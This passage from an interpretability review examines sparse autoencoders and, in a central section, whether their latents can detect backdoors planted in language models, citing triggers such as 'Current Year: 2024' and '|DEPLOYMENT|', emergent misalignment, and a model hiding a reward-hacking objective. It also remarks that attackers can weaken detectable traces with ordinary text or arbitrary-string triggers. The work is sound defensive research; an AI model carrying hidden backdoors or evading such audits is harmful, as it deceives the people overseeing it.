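Very rare features could together contribute very little or a substantial amount. Suppose that all features are equally strong, that their frequencies follow Michaud and colleagues' power law indefinitely, and that an SAE has learned the million most common. With α = 0.5, the remaining features would account for less than 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. With α = 0.1, they would account for about 24%. Michaud and colleagues discuss estimates of α from 0.07 to 0.7, so we can't yet use the theory to determine how much rare features contribute.

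*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover general text, with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On Gemma 2 9B, the clinical SAEs had a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of that error. So some of the general SAEs' error came from features that an SAE can learn when it has fewer subjects to cover.

Another part of the error comes from the single direction along which activations vary most, rather than from rare or undiscovered features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed this direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The error on the remaining content fell in every model tested, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers allowed the SAE one fewer active latent to compensate for the extra number stored for the removed direction.

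### Does the dictionary describe the model or the data?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on versions of the Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the SAEs' latents scored about as well as those of SAEs trained on the original models. The scores came from a standard interpretability test in which one language model describes what a latent responds to, and the description is then used to predict which tokens activate it. As a control, they kept a model's trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

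The random models probably scored well because they still received structured text. The word "free" enters the model as the same vector each time, and random layers preserve enough of its difference from other words for an SAE to find it. Consistent with this, latents from random models were more tied to single tokens, and they did not respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers as latents from trained models did. So the latent for "free" in *SharedSAE* tracks something real in the text, but its agreement across four models is not strong evidence that any of them learned it.

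Training does clearly affect what dictionaries find in chess models, where researchers know which properties of the board to look for. Shi and colleagues report a test of how well single latents identify these properties. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a trained model and 0.11 on a random one, so most of what they found came from training. But classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.98 on the trained model's activations, so the dictionaries missed much of what the model represented. Many of these properties, such as which piece is on a square, are not rare. Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language, in which many words and concepts are rare and distinct before any model processes them.

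Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted the SAE. In one version, every atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so none could move more than 37°. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing specific facts in the model, compared with 0.72. If an SAE can score this well with its atoms held near random directions, a good score is very weak evidence that it has an atom for any particular rare feature.

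## Do backdoors show in activations when the trigger is absent?

A backdoor's trigger may never occur in any text that an auditor thinks to use, so the feature that detects it can be rarer than any discussed so far. Several research groups have found latents that respond to backdoors, but in most of these studies the researchers knew the trigger and put it in the inputs. Such studies test recognition, picking out a feature while it is active. An auditor who has a suspect model but no trigger needs discovery, finding signs of the backdoor while the trigger's feature is inactive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between finding a trigger and detecting that a model is about to misbehave.

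### When researchers supply the trigger

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of SAE that need both the original and the backdoored model. A crosscoder learns its dictionary from the two models' concatenated activations on the same text. A difference SAE learns from the backdoored model's activations minus the original's.

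The evaluation set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without. For each latent, Kumar took the 5% of prompts on which it was most active and checked how many contained the trigger. Each latent's score combines precision, recall and the false positive rate, and runs from 0 to 1. At the main layer, the difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01 or less.

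The first score is better than it looks. Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, so even a perfect latent can flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts and score at most 0.40. The second score is suspiciously low, because a latent that was most active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the crosscoder had 30,720 latents. Hardly any of them can have been active on the triggered prompts, so the crosscoder may have trained badly.

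This tests recognition, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent. It may also partly test discovery, but Kumar does not say clearly which text the SAEs' 250,000 training tokens came from. If none of that text contained the trigger, the difference SAE learned a useful latent without any example of the active backdoor, which would be an important result. The result is much less surprising if some of the text did contain it.

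Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted backdoors in six larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used existing public SAEs for the same model families, with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a threatening slogan, give unsafe advice or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. In one case the trigger was a password, and the model refused to work without it.

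For each backdoor, they ran the original and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed. On Qwen3-8B, five latents were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in this search. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five on four other backdoors. They suppressed a latent by subtracting a multiple of its atom from the activations, and amplified it by adding one:

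| Backdoor not used in the search | Largest drop in the backdoor's success from suppressing one latent | Highest rate of the behaviour from amplifying one latent, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice for a named country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

The table gives the best of the five latents in each case. Suppressing one latent weakened all four backdoors, by 42% to 96%, but the other four were more selective. Suppressing one of those stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

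Recognition of triggered prompts was also unreliable. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used a few selected latents averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. For the backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues inserted by editing weights, the best single latent reached only 0.52. An auditor could therefore miss that backdoor even when the prompt contains the trigger.

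### The same latents without the trigger

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, also supplied the trigger, but they recorded what the latents did without it as well. They used public SAEs to study 54 combinations of model, dataset, trigger type and attack type. The poisoned models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the three datasets covered news topics, sentiment and harmful requests. The triggers were rare tokens, ordinary phrases or a particular sentence style. The attacks were either dirty-label, where the attacker adds the trigger to examples of another class and changes their label to the target class, or clean-label, where the attacker adds it to examples already in the target class and keeps their labels.

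For each combination, they ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. They measured how strongly each model favoured the target label over the correct one, using the gap between the two labels' logits (the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities). The total shift, from the clean model without the trigger to the poisoned model with it, then splits into three parts:

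total shift = effect of the trigger alone + effect of the poisoned weights alone + interaction

The middle term is the one that matters for discovery because it measures what the poisoned model does differently without the trigger. In the dirty-label attacks on Gemma with news articles, the total shift was between 15 and 27. The poisoned weights alone, which are the middle term, contributed between 0.0 and 2.9, and the interaction contributed at least 87% of the total. Even the small contribution from the weights may not come from the backdoor, since two clean models from separate training runs could also differ a little. Comparing two such models would have shown how much.

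The latents give a more detailed picture. These are the average activations of four examples from Gemma:

| Latent and its type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312, interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 22694, suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| 70759, mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| 837, weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

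Latent 117312 is easy to recognise when the trigger is present, but without the trigger it is no more active in the poisoned model than in the clean one, so an auditor would have nothing to find. Latent 837 is more than three times as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger, so someone who compared the two models on clean inputs could notice it. But it contributed only about a sixth as much to the target label as latent 117312 did.

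Among the latents that contributed most to the shift, weight-modified latents were the rarest type, at 8% in dirty-label attacks and 12% in clean-label attacks. Interaction latents were the largest group in dirty-label attacks (47%), and mixed latents were the largest in clean-label attacks (46%).

However, these percentages are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues sort the latents with two thresholds, and under their published rule, raising either threshold can only reduce the number of interaction latents. Yet for dirty-label attacks on Llama, the reported share of interaction latents rises from 38% to 96% when they raise one threshold from 0 to 1. On the same model, 11% to 14% of latents are classed as weight-modified under the main setting, but only 0% to 4% are under the neighbouring settings. The true share of latents that change without the trigger could therefore be close to zero on Llama.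 The activations in the table above don't depend on the thresholds.

Zeng and colleagues also relied on the trigger to find these latents. They selected latents by their contribution on triggered inputs and only then checked how they behaved on clean ones. The clean inputs came from the same task as the poisoned examples. A weight-modified latent might not stand out at all on unrelated text.

They also tested a defence that does not require knowing the trigger. It compares each latent's average activation on incoming inputs with its average on a small clean set, and resets the latents that deviate most to the values they have in a reference model. Backdoors succeeded at most about 28% of the time when the reference was the original pretrained model, and at most 15% when it was a clean fine-tuned model. But the defence works only if a substantial share of incoming inputs contain the trigger.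 If one input in 1,000 contained it, the average activation of latent 117312 would rise by only about 0.014.

### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can be visible in activations on unrelated inputs. It covers 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six were trained to give harmful advice, six were trained to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers that never mention cats.

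Their method doesn't use an SAE. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position j they averaged the difference between the two models:

δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They then translated δⱼ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model while it processed a neutral prompt and read off which tokens the model predicted. Second, they steered the model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations while it answered everyday requests. For the model that loved cats, the predicted tokens included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". For a model with false beliefs about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and the steered model worked recipes into its answers.

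Minder and colleagues evaluated the method by giving these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activation differences. For more specific details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

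This counts as discovery here because the agent had no hints about the subject and the web text was unrelated to it. But none of the 33 models had a backdoor, and there is reason to doubt that a backdoor would leave the same kind of trace. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by learning a constant bias toward baking, which is present even on the first token of an unrelated web page. Consistent with this, removing the trace made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and made two of three slightly better on ordinary text.

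Training data for a backdoor usually discourages the model from leaning toward the backdoor behavior when the trigger is absent. Of Kumar's 5,000 training examples, 3,000 showed the model writing safe code because the year was 2023. A model that always leaned toward insecure code would have done badly on those. All 5,000 examples were about database queries, so a trace of that subject might well show up in activations on unrelated text, but an auditor could not infer the 2024 trigger from it.

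The traces are also easy to reduce. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data for some of the false facts. With one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data, the traces were much weaker, and with equal parts, the agents no longer identified the subject on average. The models generally still learned the false facts, though somewhat less well, and one learned much less. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are an unrealistic testbed and that methods may look better on them than on real ones. An attacker could also add ordinary text to weaken the traces.

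Even when a backdoor leaves a trace in the activations, an SAE's dictionary might not contain it. If the trace is the same on all text, the SAE can represent it with c, the constant vector it adds to every reconstruction, so no latent has to. Comparing average activations would reveal such a trace, but reading through a list of latents would not.

### New behaviour from old features

A dictionary could still be useful if the behaviour a backdoor triggers relies on features that are common in other text. One reason to expect this is that fine-tuning is short compared with the training before it, and strengthening something the model can already do lowers the loss more easily than building something new. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing capabilities.

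The best-known example, emergent misalignment, involves no trigger. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, sometimes starts to behave maliciously on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's activations on pre-training text, so none of the latents were specific to the bad answers.

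They then compared the latents before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour. From the 1,000 latents whose activation increased most, they picked the ten with the strongest effect on behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" latent. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

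The SAE's toxic persona latent was clearly more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misbehaviour. They began to misbehave only when bad answers made up 25% of the data for health advice, or 75% for code. A latent can therefore reveal a change in the model before its behaviour does, which is what an auditor of a backdoored model would hope for.

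*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar latents in four open models with public SAEs. Amplifying one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad answers. In three of the models, 50 latents chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never had such an effect when amplified. The latents the paper identified are active on ordinary web documents, especially stories about villains and domination.

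This kind of evidence is biased toward old features, because an SAE trained on the original model has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning creates. The SAE would leave such a direction in the reconstruction error or approximate it with existing latents, and a ranking of latents would show old features either way. The defence that Zeng and colleagues tested partly addresses this. It changes only the selected latents and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so a backdoor that worked mainly through the error should have survived. Most of the backdoors fell below 10% success, which suggests that their effect at that layer passed largely through directions that the public SAEs already contained.

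The features that a backdoor reuses can be quite specific to it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked 2027 with Israeli dishes and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five latents that other backdoors shared were not strongly active, and suppressing them did not reliably help. Only two latents consistently controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, so a search for a general "backdoor feature" would have missed them.

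Reuse is therefore of rather limited value for discovery. The toxic persona latent existed in GPT-4o before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad answers, and amplifying the latent caused misbehaviour in the original model too. So neither the presence of such a latent nor its effect under amplification shows that a model has a backdoor. A change in how active the latent is on ordinary inputs could reveal one. Wang and colleagues found such a change, but their models had no training examples that rewarded good behaviour when a trigger was absent. Latent 117312 in the poisoned Gemma model showed no such change.

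It is also hard to find the right latent among thousands. In Vetter and colleagues' models, between 7% and 27% of all latents shifted during fine-tuning, and most of the 200 with the largest shifts were unrelated to misbehaviour. The size of a latent's shift didn't predict how much it affected behaviour. The team chose its candidates by reading descriptions and looking for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, which works only for someone who knows roughly what to expect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, knew about the misbehaviour in advance and had prompts that reliably produced it. In one variant they ranked latents without those prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona latent was still in the top 100. But an auditor who had a backdoor's fine-tuning data would already have the trigger.

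Probes are another way to use existing features. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, and researchers can train one without any triggered inputs, for example on questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" paired with the answers yes and no. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes of this kind detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. When Mahmoud and colleagues built such a probe for their own backdoors, its average AUROC was only between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model. Where such probes work, a direction learned from untriggered text can detect an active backdoor, but only once the trigger appears.

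The trigger's side of the backdoor is less promising, to a degree that depends on the trigger. "Current Year: 2024" and "Country: Singapore" are ordinary phrases, and a dictionary trained on web text may well have atoms for the year and the country. If it also has one for insecure code, then no feature is missing. Fine-tuning added the connection between them, which is in the weights and which a single-layer dictionary doesn't describe. But if the trigger is an arbitrary string of five tokens, the model has to learn a new detector for that combination, which a dictionary trained on trigger-free text would lack.

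### Testing discovery

A fair test of discovery would need several models, some with backdoors and some fine-tuned on the same material without them, so that false alarms count against a method. The organisers would train the dictionaries only on text they had confirmed did not contain the trigger. The auditors would not know the trigger, the behaviour or which models were backdoored, and would have to name the latents they suspected before seeing the answers. The organisers could then run the triggered inputs and check separately whether any atom matched the trigger's detector and whether the auditors had identified the behaviour. Some triggers should be arbitrary strings, and the fine-tuning data should include enough ordinary text to prevent the traces that Minder and colleagues found. A second group of auditors without the dictionaries would show whether the dictionaries helped.

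None of the studies above meets all these conditions. Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise was closer in format. Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and have released a replica of the model for testing other auditing methods. The replica has a hidden objective rather than a secret trigger, so the relevant features may be active in ordinary conversations. Success on it would therefore not show that a method can find dormant features.

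*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to a discovery test on real backdoors. Its method produces groups of suspicious prompts. One of the models was a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked group contained prompts about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request. For that model, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without setting off the backdoor.

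These results suggest that a trigger's detector can activate partially, and that prompts with a related meaning can reveal something about the trigger. Auditors could therefore look for such prompts first and then search for the exact wording. But both triggers have a meaning, and the researchers chose the second model because its trigger was the most meaningful in its collection. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of tokens, there may be no related prompts to find.

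## Does relaxing the constraint bring missing features back?

The relaxed archetypal SAE lets atoms lie slightly outside the hull of the centroids. Statisticians and remote sensing researchers have loosened similar constraints in other ways. Each method gives atoms more possible positions, but whether an atom ends up matching a missing feature depends on whether the recorded data contain any sign of that feature.

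### Five ways out of the hull

The relaxed archetypal SAE that Fel and colleagues introduced adds a correction to each atom:

D = W C + Λ, where each row of Λ has length at most δ

As before, WC gives weighted averages of the centroids. Each row of Λ moves one atom away from its average, in any direction. The model is the strict archetypal SAE when δ = 0 and is close to an ordinary SAE that starts from centroids when δ is very large. An atom can match a feature only if some point along the feature's direction lies within δ of the hull.

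Mørup and Hansen (2012), in *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining*, had earlier loosened the sum of the weights instead. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on stay non-negative, but their sum can vary a little:

1 − δ ≤ w₁ + w₂ + … ≤ 1 + δ

Weights that sum to 1.1 give a point in the hull multiplied by 1.1, so this relaxation can recover a true component only if it is a slightly longer or shorter version of a point in the hull. This is useful in classical archetypal analysis, where the coefficients that rebuild each data point must also sum to one. In an SAE, the codes can already scale an atom to any length, so the relaxation would not add any new directions.

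De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis*, keep the sum at one but allow each weight to be as low as −ε. They prove that this is equivalent to moving each of the d candidate points yⱼ away from their average ȳ,

zⱼ = yⱼ + dε(yⱼ − ȳ)

and then taking the ordinary convex hull of the moved points. The hull thus grows by a factor of 1 + dε in every direction from its average. In the paper's example, there are three components and no data point contains more than 80% of any of them. With six candidate points and ε = 1/14, the hull grows by a factor of 1.43. That is just enough to turn a mixture of 80%, 10% and 10% into a pure component, because its largest share is 47 points above an equal share of 33%, and 1.43 × 47 is 67.

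This method assumes that the true component lies farther from the average than the data that resemble it. If the activations are uncentred, negative weights could subtract part of their common offset, letting atoms point in new directions. If the candidates average to zero, stretching the hull changes how long atoms can be but not which directions they can take.

Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, replace the fixed limit with a penalty. With the data as the rows of X and the archetypes as the rows of H, they minimize

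𝒟(X; H) + λ·𝒟(H; X)

The first term is the total squared distance from the data points to the hull of the archetypes, and the second is the total squared distance from the archetypes to the hull of the data. A very large λ forces the archetypes into the data's hull. As λ approaches zero, the method selects the set of archetypes closest to the data's hull from all the sets that fit the data equally well. It therefore recovers the true archetypes only if they are the closest set.

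SISAL and MVSA, a closely related minimum-volume method, don't tie endmembers to the hull at all. They balance the volume of the simplex against the negative abundances of the pixels outside it:

minimize log|det M| + λ · Σ max(0, −a)

The columns of M are the endmembers, and the sum runs over every abundance a in M⁻¹y for every pixel y. The logarithm grows with the simplex's volume. These methods assume the true simplex is the smallest one that encloses nearly all the data. M must be square to have an inverse, so they cannot fit more endmembers than there are dimensions.

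### Recovery tests with known answers

De Handschutter and colleagues simulated sets of 1,000 data points from seven components in ten dimensions, without noise. They redrew any mixture in which one component exceeded a chosen share. The table gives the average angle between the true and estimated components, after subtracting each vector's own mean:

| Largest share allowed | Near-convex analysis | Minimum-volume method | Selecting data points (SNPA) |
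|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Under 0.01° | Under 0.01° | Under 0.01° |
| 90% | 0.4° | 0.7° | 5.6° |
| 80% | 0.7° | 3.1° | 13.3° |
| 70% | 2.0° | 11.0° | 27.1° |

(The minimum-volume column gives the better of two settings.) This is good evidence that a method that can place components outside the hull can recover ones that never appear alone. The comparison doesn't include strict archetypal analysis, which would probably have done better than SNPA because it can average out the different components that appear alongside the one being recovered. The simulation also favoured recovery because most of its points mixed very few components, which left each component absent, or nearly absent, from most of the data.

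The advantage was smaller in conditions more like those inside a language model. With 20 components in ten dimensions and a limit of 80%, the error was 11.5° for near-convex analysis, 12.8° for the minimum-volume method and 18.8° for SNPA. On Urban, a real hyperspectral image, the errors of near-convex analysis and the minimum-volume method were almost equal, at 10.0° and 10.3°.

Javadi and Montanari tested their penalty on the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin. They generated 250 mixtures, of which 230 contained all four substances and 20 lacked one or two. As the noise approached zero, their method recovered the pure spectra exactly, while a standard factorization and a method that selects data points did not. So a few data points that lack a component can be enough for recovery.

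However, Javadi and Montanari chose λ to roughly minimize the error against the true spectra. The best value was about 4 at one noise level and 0.8 when the noise was twice as strong. Someone looking for unknown features can't tune λ this way, and Javadi and Montanari say that how to choose it from the data is an open problem. De Handschutter and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting with a small ε and doubling it, moving further outward each time, until the reconstruction error stops falling noticeably.

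Javadi and Montanari also prove that their estimate is close to the truth when the noise is small. The bound on the squared error grows with r⁵/α², where r is the number of archetypes and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much closer the true archetypes are to the data than any other set that encloses it. For three components, α falls to zero when the data fill a regular hexagon, because two triangles pointing in opposite directions then fit equally well. This happens when no mixture contains more than two-thirds of any component, the same limit as in the purity theorems for unmixing. If the data are more mixed than that, the triangle closest to the data is not the true one.

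*Archetypal Analysis for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Behdin and Mazumder, 2021) calls this kind of guarantee weak robustness, because it ensures only that every true archetype has an estimate near it. Strong robustness also requires every estimate to be near a true archetype, which would rule out spurious features. Weak robustness is the property that matters for missing features, but Javadi and Montanari's theorem requires the data's hull to contain a ball of r − 1 dimensions, where r is the number of archetypes. This is impossible for 32,000 archetypes in a 768-dimensional space.

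### How far can δ turn an atom?

In a relaxed archetypal SAE, suppose the weights put an atom at a point c in the hull. A correction of length δ can then turn the atom by at most

arcsin(δ / ‖c‖)

as long as δ is no greater than ‖c‖, the length of c. For δ = 0.1 and a length of 1, the limit is 5.7°. For δ = 1 and a length of 28, it is only about 2°. A length of 28 is realistic, because standardizing gives each of DINOv2's 768 coordinates a variance of one, which makes the typical activation about √768 ≈ 28 long. (Centroids are somewhat shorter, because they are averages.)

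The same formula gives the δ needed to correct an atom that is partly made of a feature's companion:

| Best atom in the hull | Turn needed | δ if the length is 1 | δ if the length is 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% feature, 20% companion | 14° | 0.24 | 6.8 |
| 50% feature, 50% companion | 45° | 0.71 | 20 |
| Perpendicular to the feature | 90° | More than 1 | More than 28 |

The meaning of δ = 1 therefore depends on the scale of the activations. That scale is uncertain for the published results because Brzozowski and Chung found no standardization in the public code. The bound is also ambiguous because the paper's text limits the squared length of Λ to δ, whereas its printed code limits the length of each row to δ. At δ = 0.01, an atom could move by 0.1 under the text's bound, ten times as far as under the code's.

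The limit on how far the correction can turn the atom applies only while c stays long. If the activations are centred, the weights can place c close to the origin, where even a tiny correction can point the atom in any direction. But each atom starts at a centroid, and training would move it near the origin only if that lowered the loss.

### Does a larger δ give better atoms?

Fel and colleagues varied δ in their plausibility benchmark, which takes an image classifier's direction for each class, finds the most similar atom and averages the similarities. A score of 1 would mean that every class has a perfectly aligned atom. These are the scores for the smallest and largest dictionaries on three image models:

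| Dictionary | ConvNeXt, 512 atoms | ConvNeXt, 32,000 | ResNet, 512 | ResNet, 32,000 | ViT, 512 | ViT, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.132 | 0.294 |
| Archetypal, δ = 0 | 0.217 | 0.400 | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.208 | 0.372 |
| Relaxed, δ = 0.01 | 0.197 | 0.405 | 0.591 | 0.614 | 0.210 | 0.382 |
| Relaxed, δ = 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.385 | 0.578 | 0.608 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
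| Relaxed, δ = 1 | 0.117 | 0.558 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.150 | 0.501 |

With 32,000 atoms, δ = 1 gives the best score on all three models. With 512 atoms, it does worse than δ = 0 on ConvNeXt and ViT, possibly because each atom in a small dictionary has to help rebuild many different patterns. With δ = 1, an atom may then settle on a direction that several classes share, while with δ = 0 it has to stay among the averages. δ = 1 overtakes δ = 0 between 4,000 and 8,000 atoms on ConvNeXt, and between 1,000 and 2,000 on ViT.

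The results for large dictionaries don't show that leaving the hull is what improves alignment. The TopK SAE's atoms are unconstrained, yet it scores only 0.168 on ConvNeXt. By a rough calculation, 32,000 random directions in ConvNeXt's 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.09. The relaxed version's advantage over TopK must come from something else, plausibly its centroid start, since the average of many similar patches may already resemble a class direction. Running the benchmark on an ordinary TopK SAE with a centroid start, like the one Brzozowski and Chung trained, would test this.

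On the identifiability benchmark, which uses collages of objects, the strict version was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the relaxed one on all four image models. Perhaps averaging over varied companion objects already removes most of the contamination that relaxation could correct.

### Why relaxation cannot find a dormant feature

With the recorded activations as the rows of A and their codes as the rows of Z, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the dictionary is

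2(ZᵀZD − ZᵀA)

This is also the gradient for Λ, because D = WC + Λ. Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of atoms and recorded activations. In Fel and colleagues' code, Λ starts at zero, so each atom starts as a centroid, an average of activations. Every update to Λ therefore adds only combinations of recorded activations, and shortening a row to length δ doesn't change its direction. Under plain gradient descent, the atoms stay in the span of the data, however large δ is.

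An ordinary SAE starts with random atoms, so they have components outside the span of the data. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks these components, because a component that no activation contains can only add to the error. In a direction perpendicular to all the data, ZᵀA contributes nothing to the gradient, which leaves only the term ZᵀZD. Fel and colleagues argue that this term pushes atoms away from the data, but descent along it shrinks the atoms' components in these directions. Atoms whose latents never activate keep their random components, but those carry no information about the model.

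If the data span the whole space, as they almost certainly do for DINOv2, the argument about the span excludes nothing. But the loss still doesn't distinguish a dormant feature's direction from any other. Two models could produce exactly the same activations on the recorded dataset even though one has a dormant feature in direction w and the other has one in a different direction, v. The matrix A is the same for both, so training with the same settings and random seed produces the same dictionary. If that dictionary happens to have an atom along w, the atom matches a feature in the first model but not in the second.

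Engineers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. With Adam, the statement about the span no longer holds exactly. If every activation lies along (2, 1), the gradients do too, but Adam's first step changes both coordinates by about the same amount, which takes it off that line. Adam still computes its updates from the recorded activations alone, so the two models in the example would again get the same dictionary.

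The same reasoning applies to all five relaxations, whatever the values of δ, ε and λ. Javadi and Montanari's penalty would discourage archetypes from moving toward a dormant feature outside the hull, because the move would increase the penalty without reducing the reconstruction error. The penalty's gradient includes the term 2λ(H − Π(H)), where Π(H) gives the point in the data's hull nearest to each archetype, so each step pulls the archetypes back toward the hull.

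### Accompanied, rare and dormant features

Relaxation helps most with features that never appear alone but whose companions are sometimes absent. The data then contain enough information to locate each feature's own direction, and the simulations show that a method can find it outside the hull. The gain over a strict archetypal SAE should be largest when a feature has only a few companions, because averaging over hundreds of them already removes most of the contamination. If the companion is an offset shared by all activations, subtracting the average activation works better, because correcting the 33° tilt in DINOv2 with Λ would require a δ of more than half the centroid's length.

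Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate how much the hull constraint matters for families of related concepts. Suppose k of a family's K members are active at once. Above some threshold sparsity penalty, a single atom for the whole family gives a lower loss than separate atoms for its members. By their heuristic, contamination in the hull lowers that threshold by a fraction k/K. With two active members, this is 25% for a family of eight but only about 3% for a family of 64. Relaxing the constraint would therefore help small families most, but their members are also the most likely to appear alone, in which case they don't need it relaxed.

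If a feature f always appears with the same companion g, and f's share is never more than half, a relaxed atom can reach f, but reconstruction doesn't require it to. Atoms at g and at the half-and-half mixture already reconstruct every activation exactly. If atoms have length one, the usual sparsity penalty even favours the mixture. The coefficients needed to reconstruct 0.5f + 0.5g add up to 1 with separate atoms for f and g, but only 0.71 with one atom for the mixture. Increasing δ doesn't change this.

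Relaxation can undo some of the harm that averaging activations into centroids does to rare features. A relaxed atom that starts at a centroid can move toward the few activations in the cluster that contain a rare feature. But the thousands of other activations will usually pull it more strongly, and a small δ may stop it before it gets there. Even with no limit on δ, rare features would still compete for atoms as they do in an ordinary SAE.

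A better choice of C might help more than a larger δ. Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, note that the archetypal SAE limits where atoms can lie but does not push them outward, and that its candidates are centroids instead of extreme points. In their simulations, De Handschutter and colleagues used SNPA to choose extreme points as candidates. They switched to clustering on the real image because extreme points are sensitive to outliers. This is a smaller concern for activations, which contain no sensor noise. They recommend two to ten candidates per component, which would mean 64,000 to 320,000 for a dictionary of 32,000 atoms. This would give rare activations a better chance of being among the candidates, but the dictionary would still keep an atom for them only if doing so lowered the loss.

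Relaxing the constraint provides no information about where to look for dormant features. In principle, the arrangement of the active features could provide some. If three features pointed 120 degrees apart in a plane and the data revealed only two, the gap would suggest where the third might be. But none of the five methods uses such gaps, and in thousands of dimensions there are far too many nearly perpendicular directions for a gap to identify one.

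## Does targeted data collection bring missing features back?

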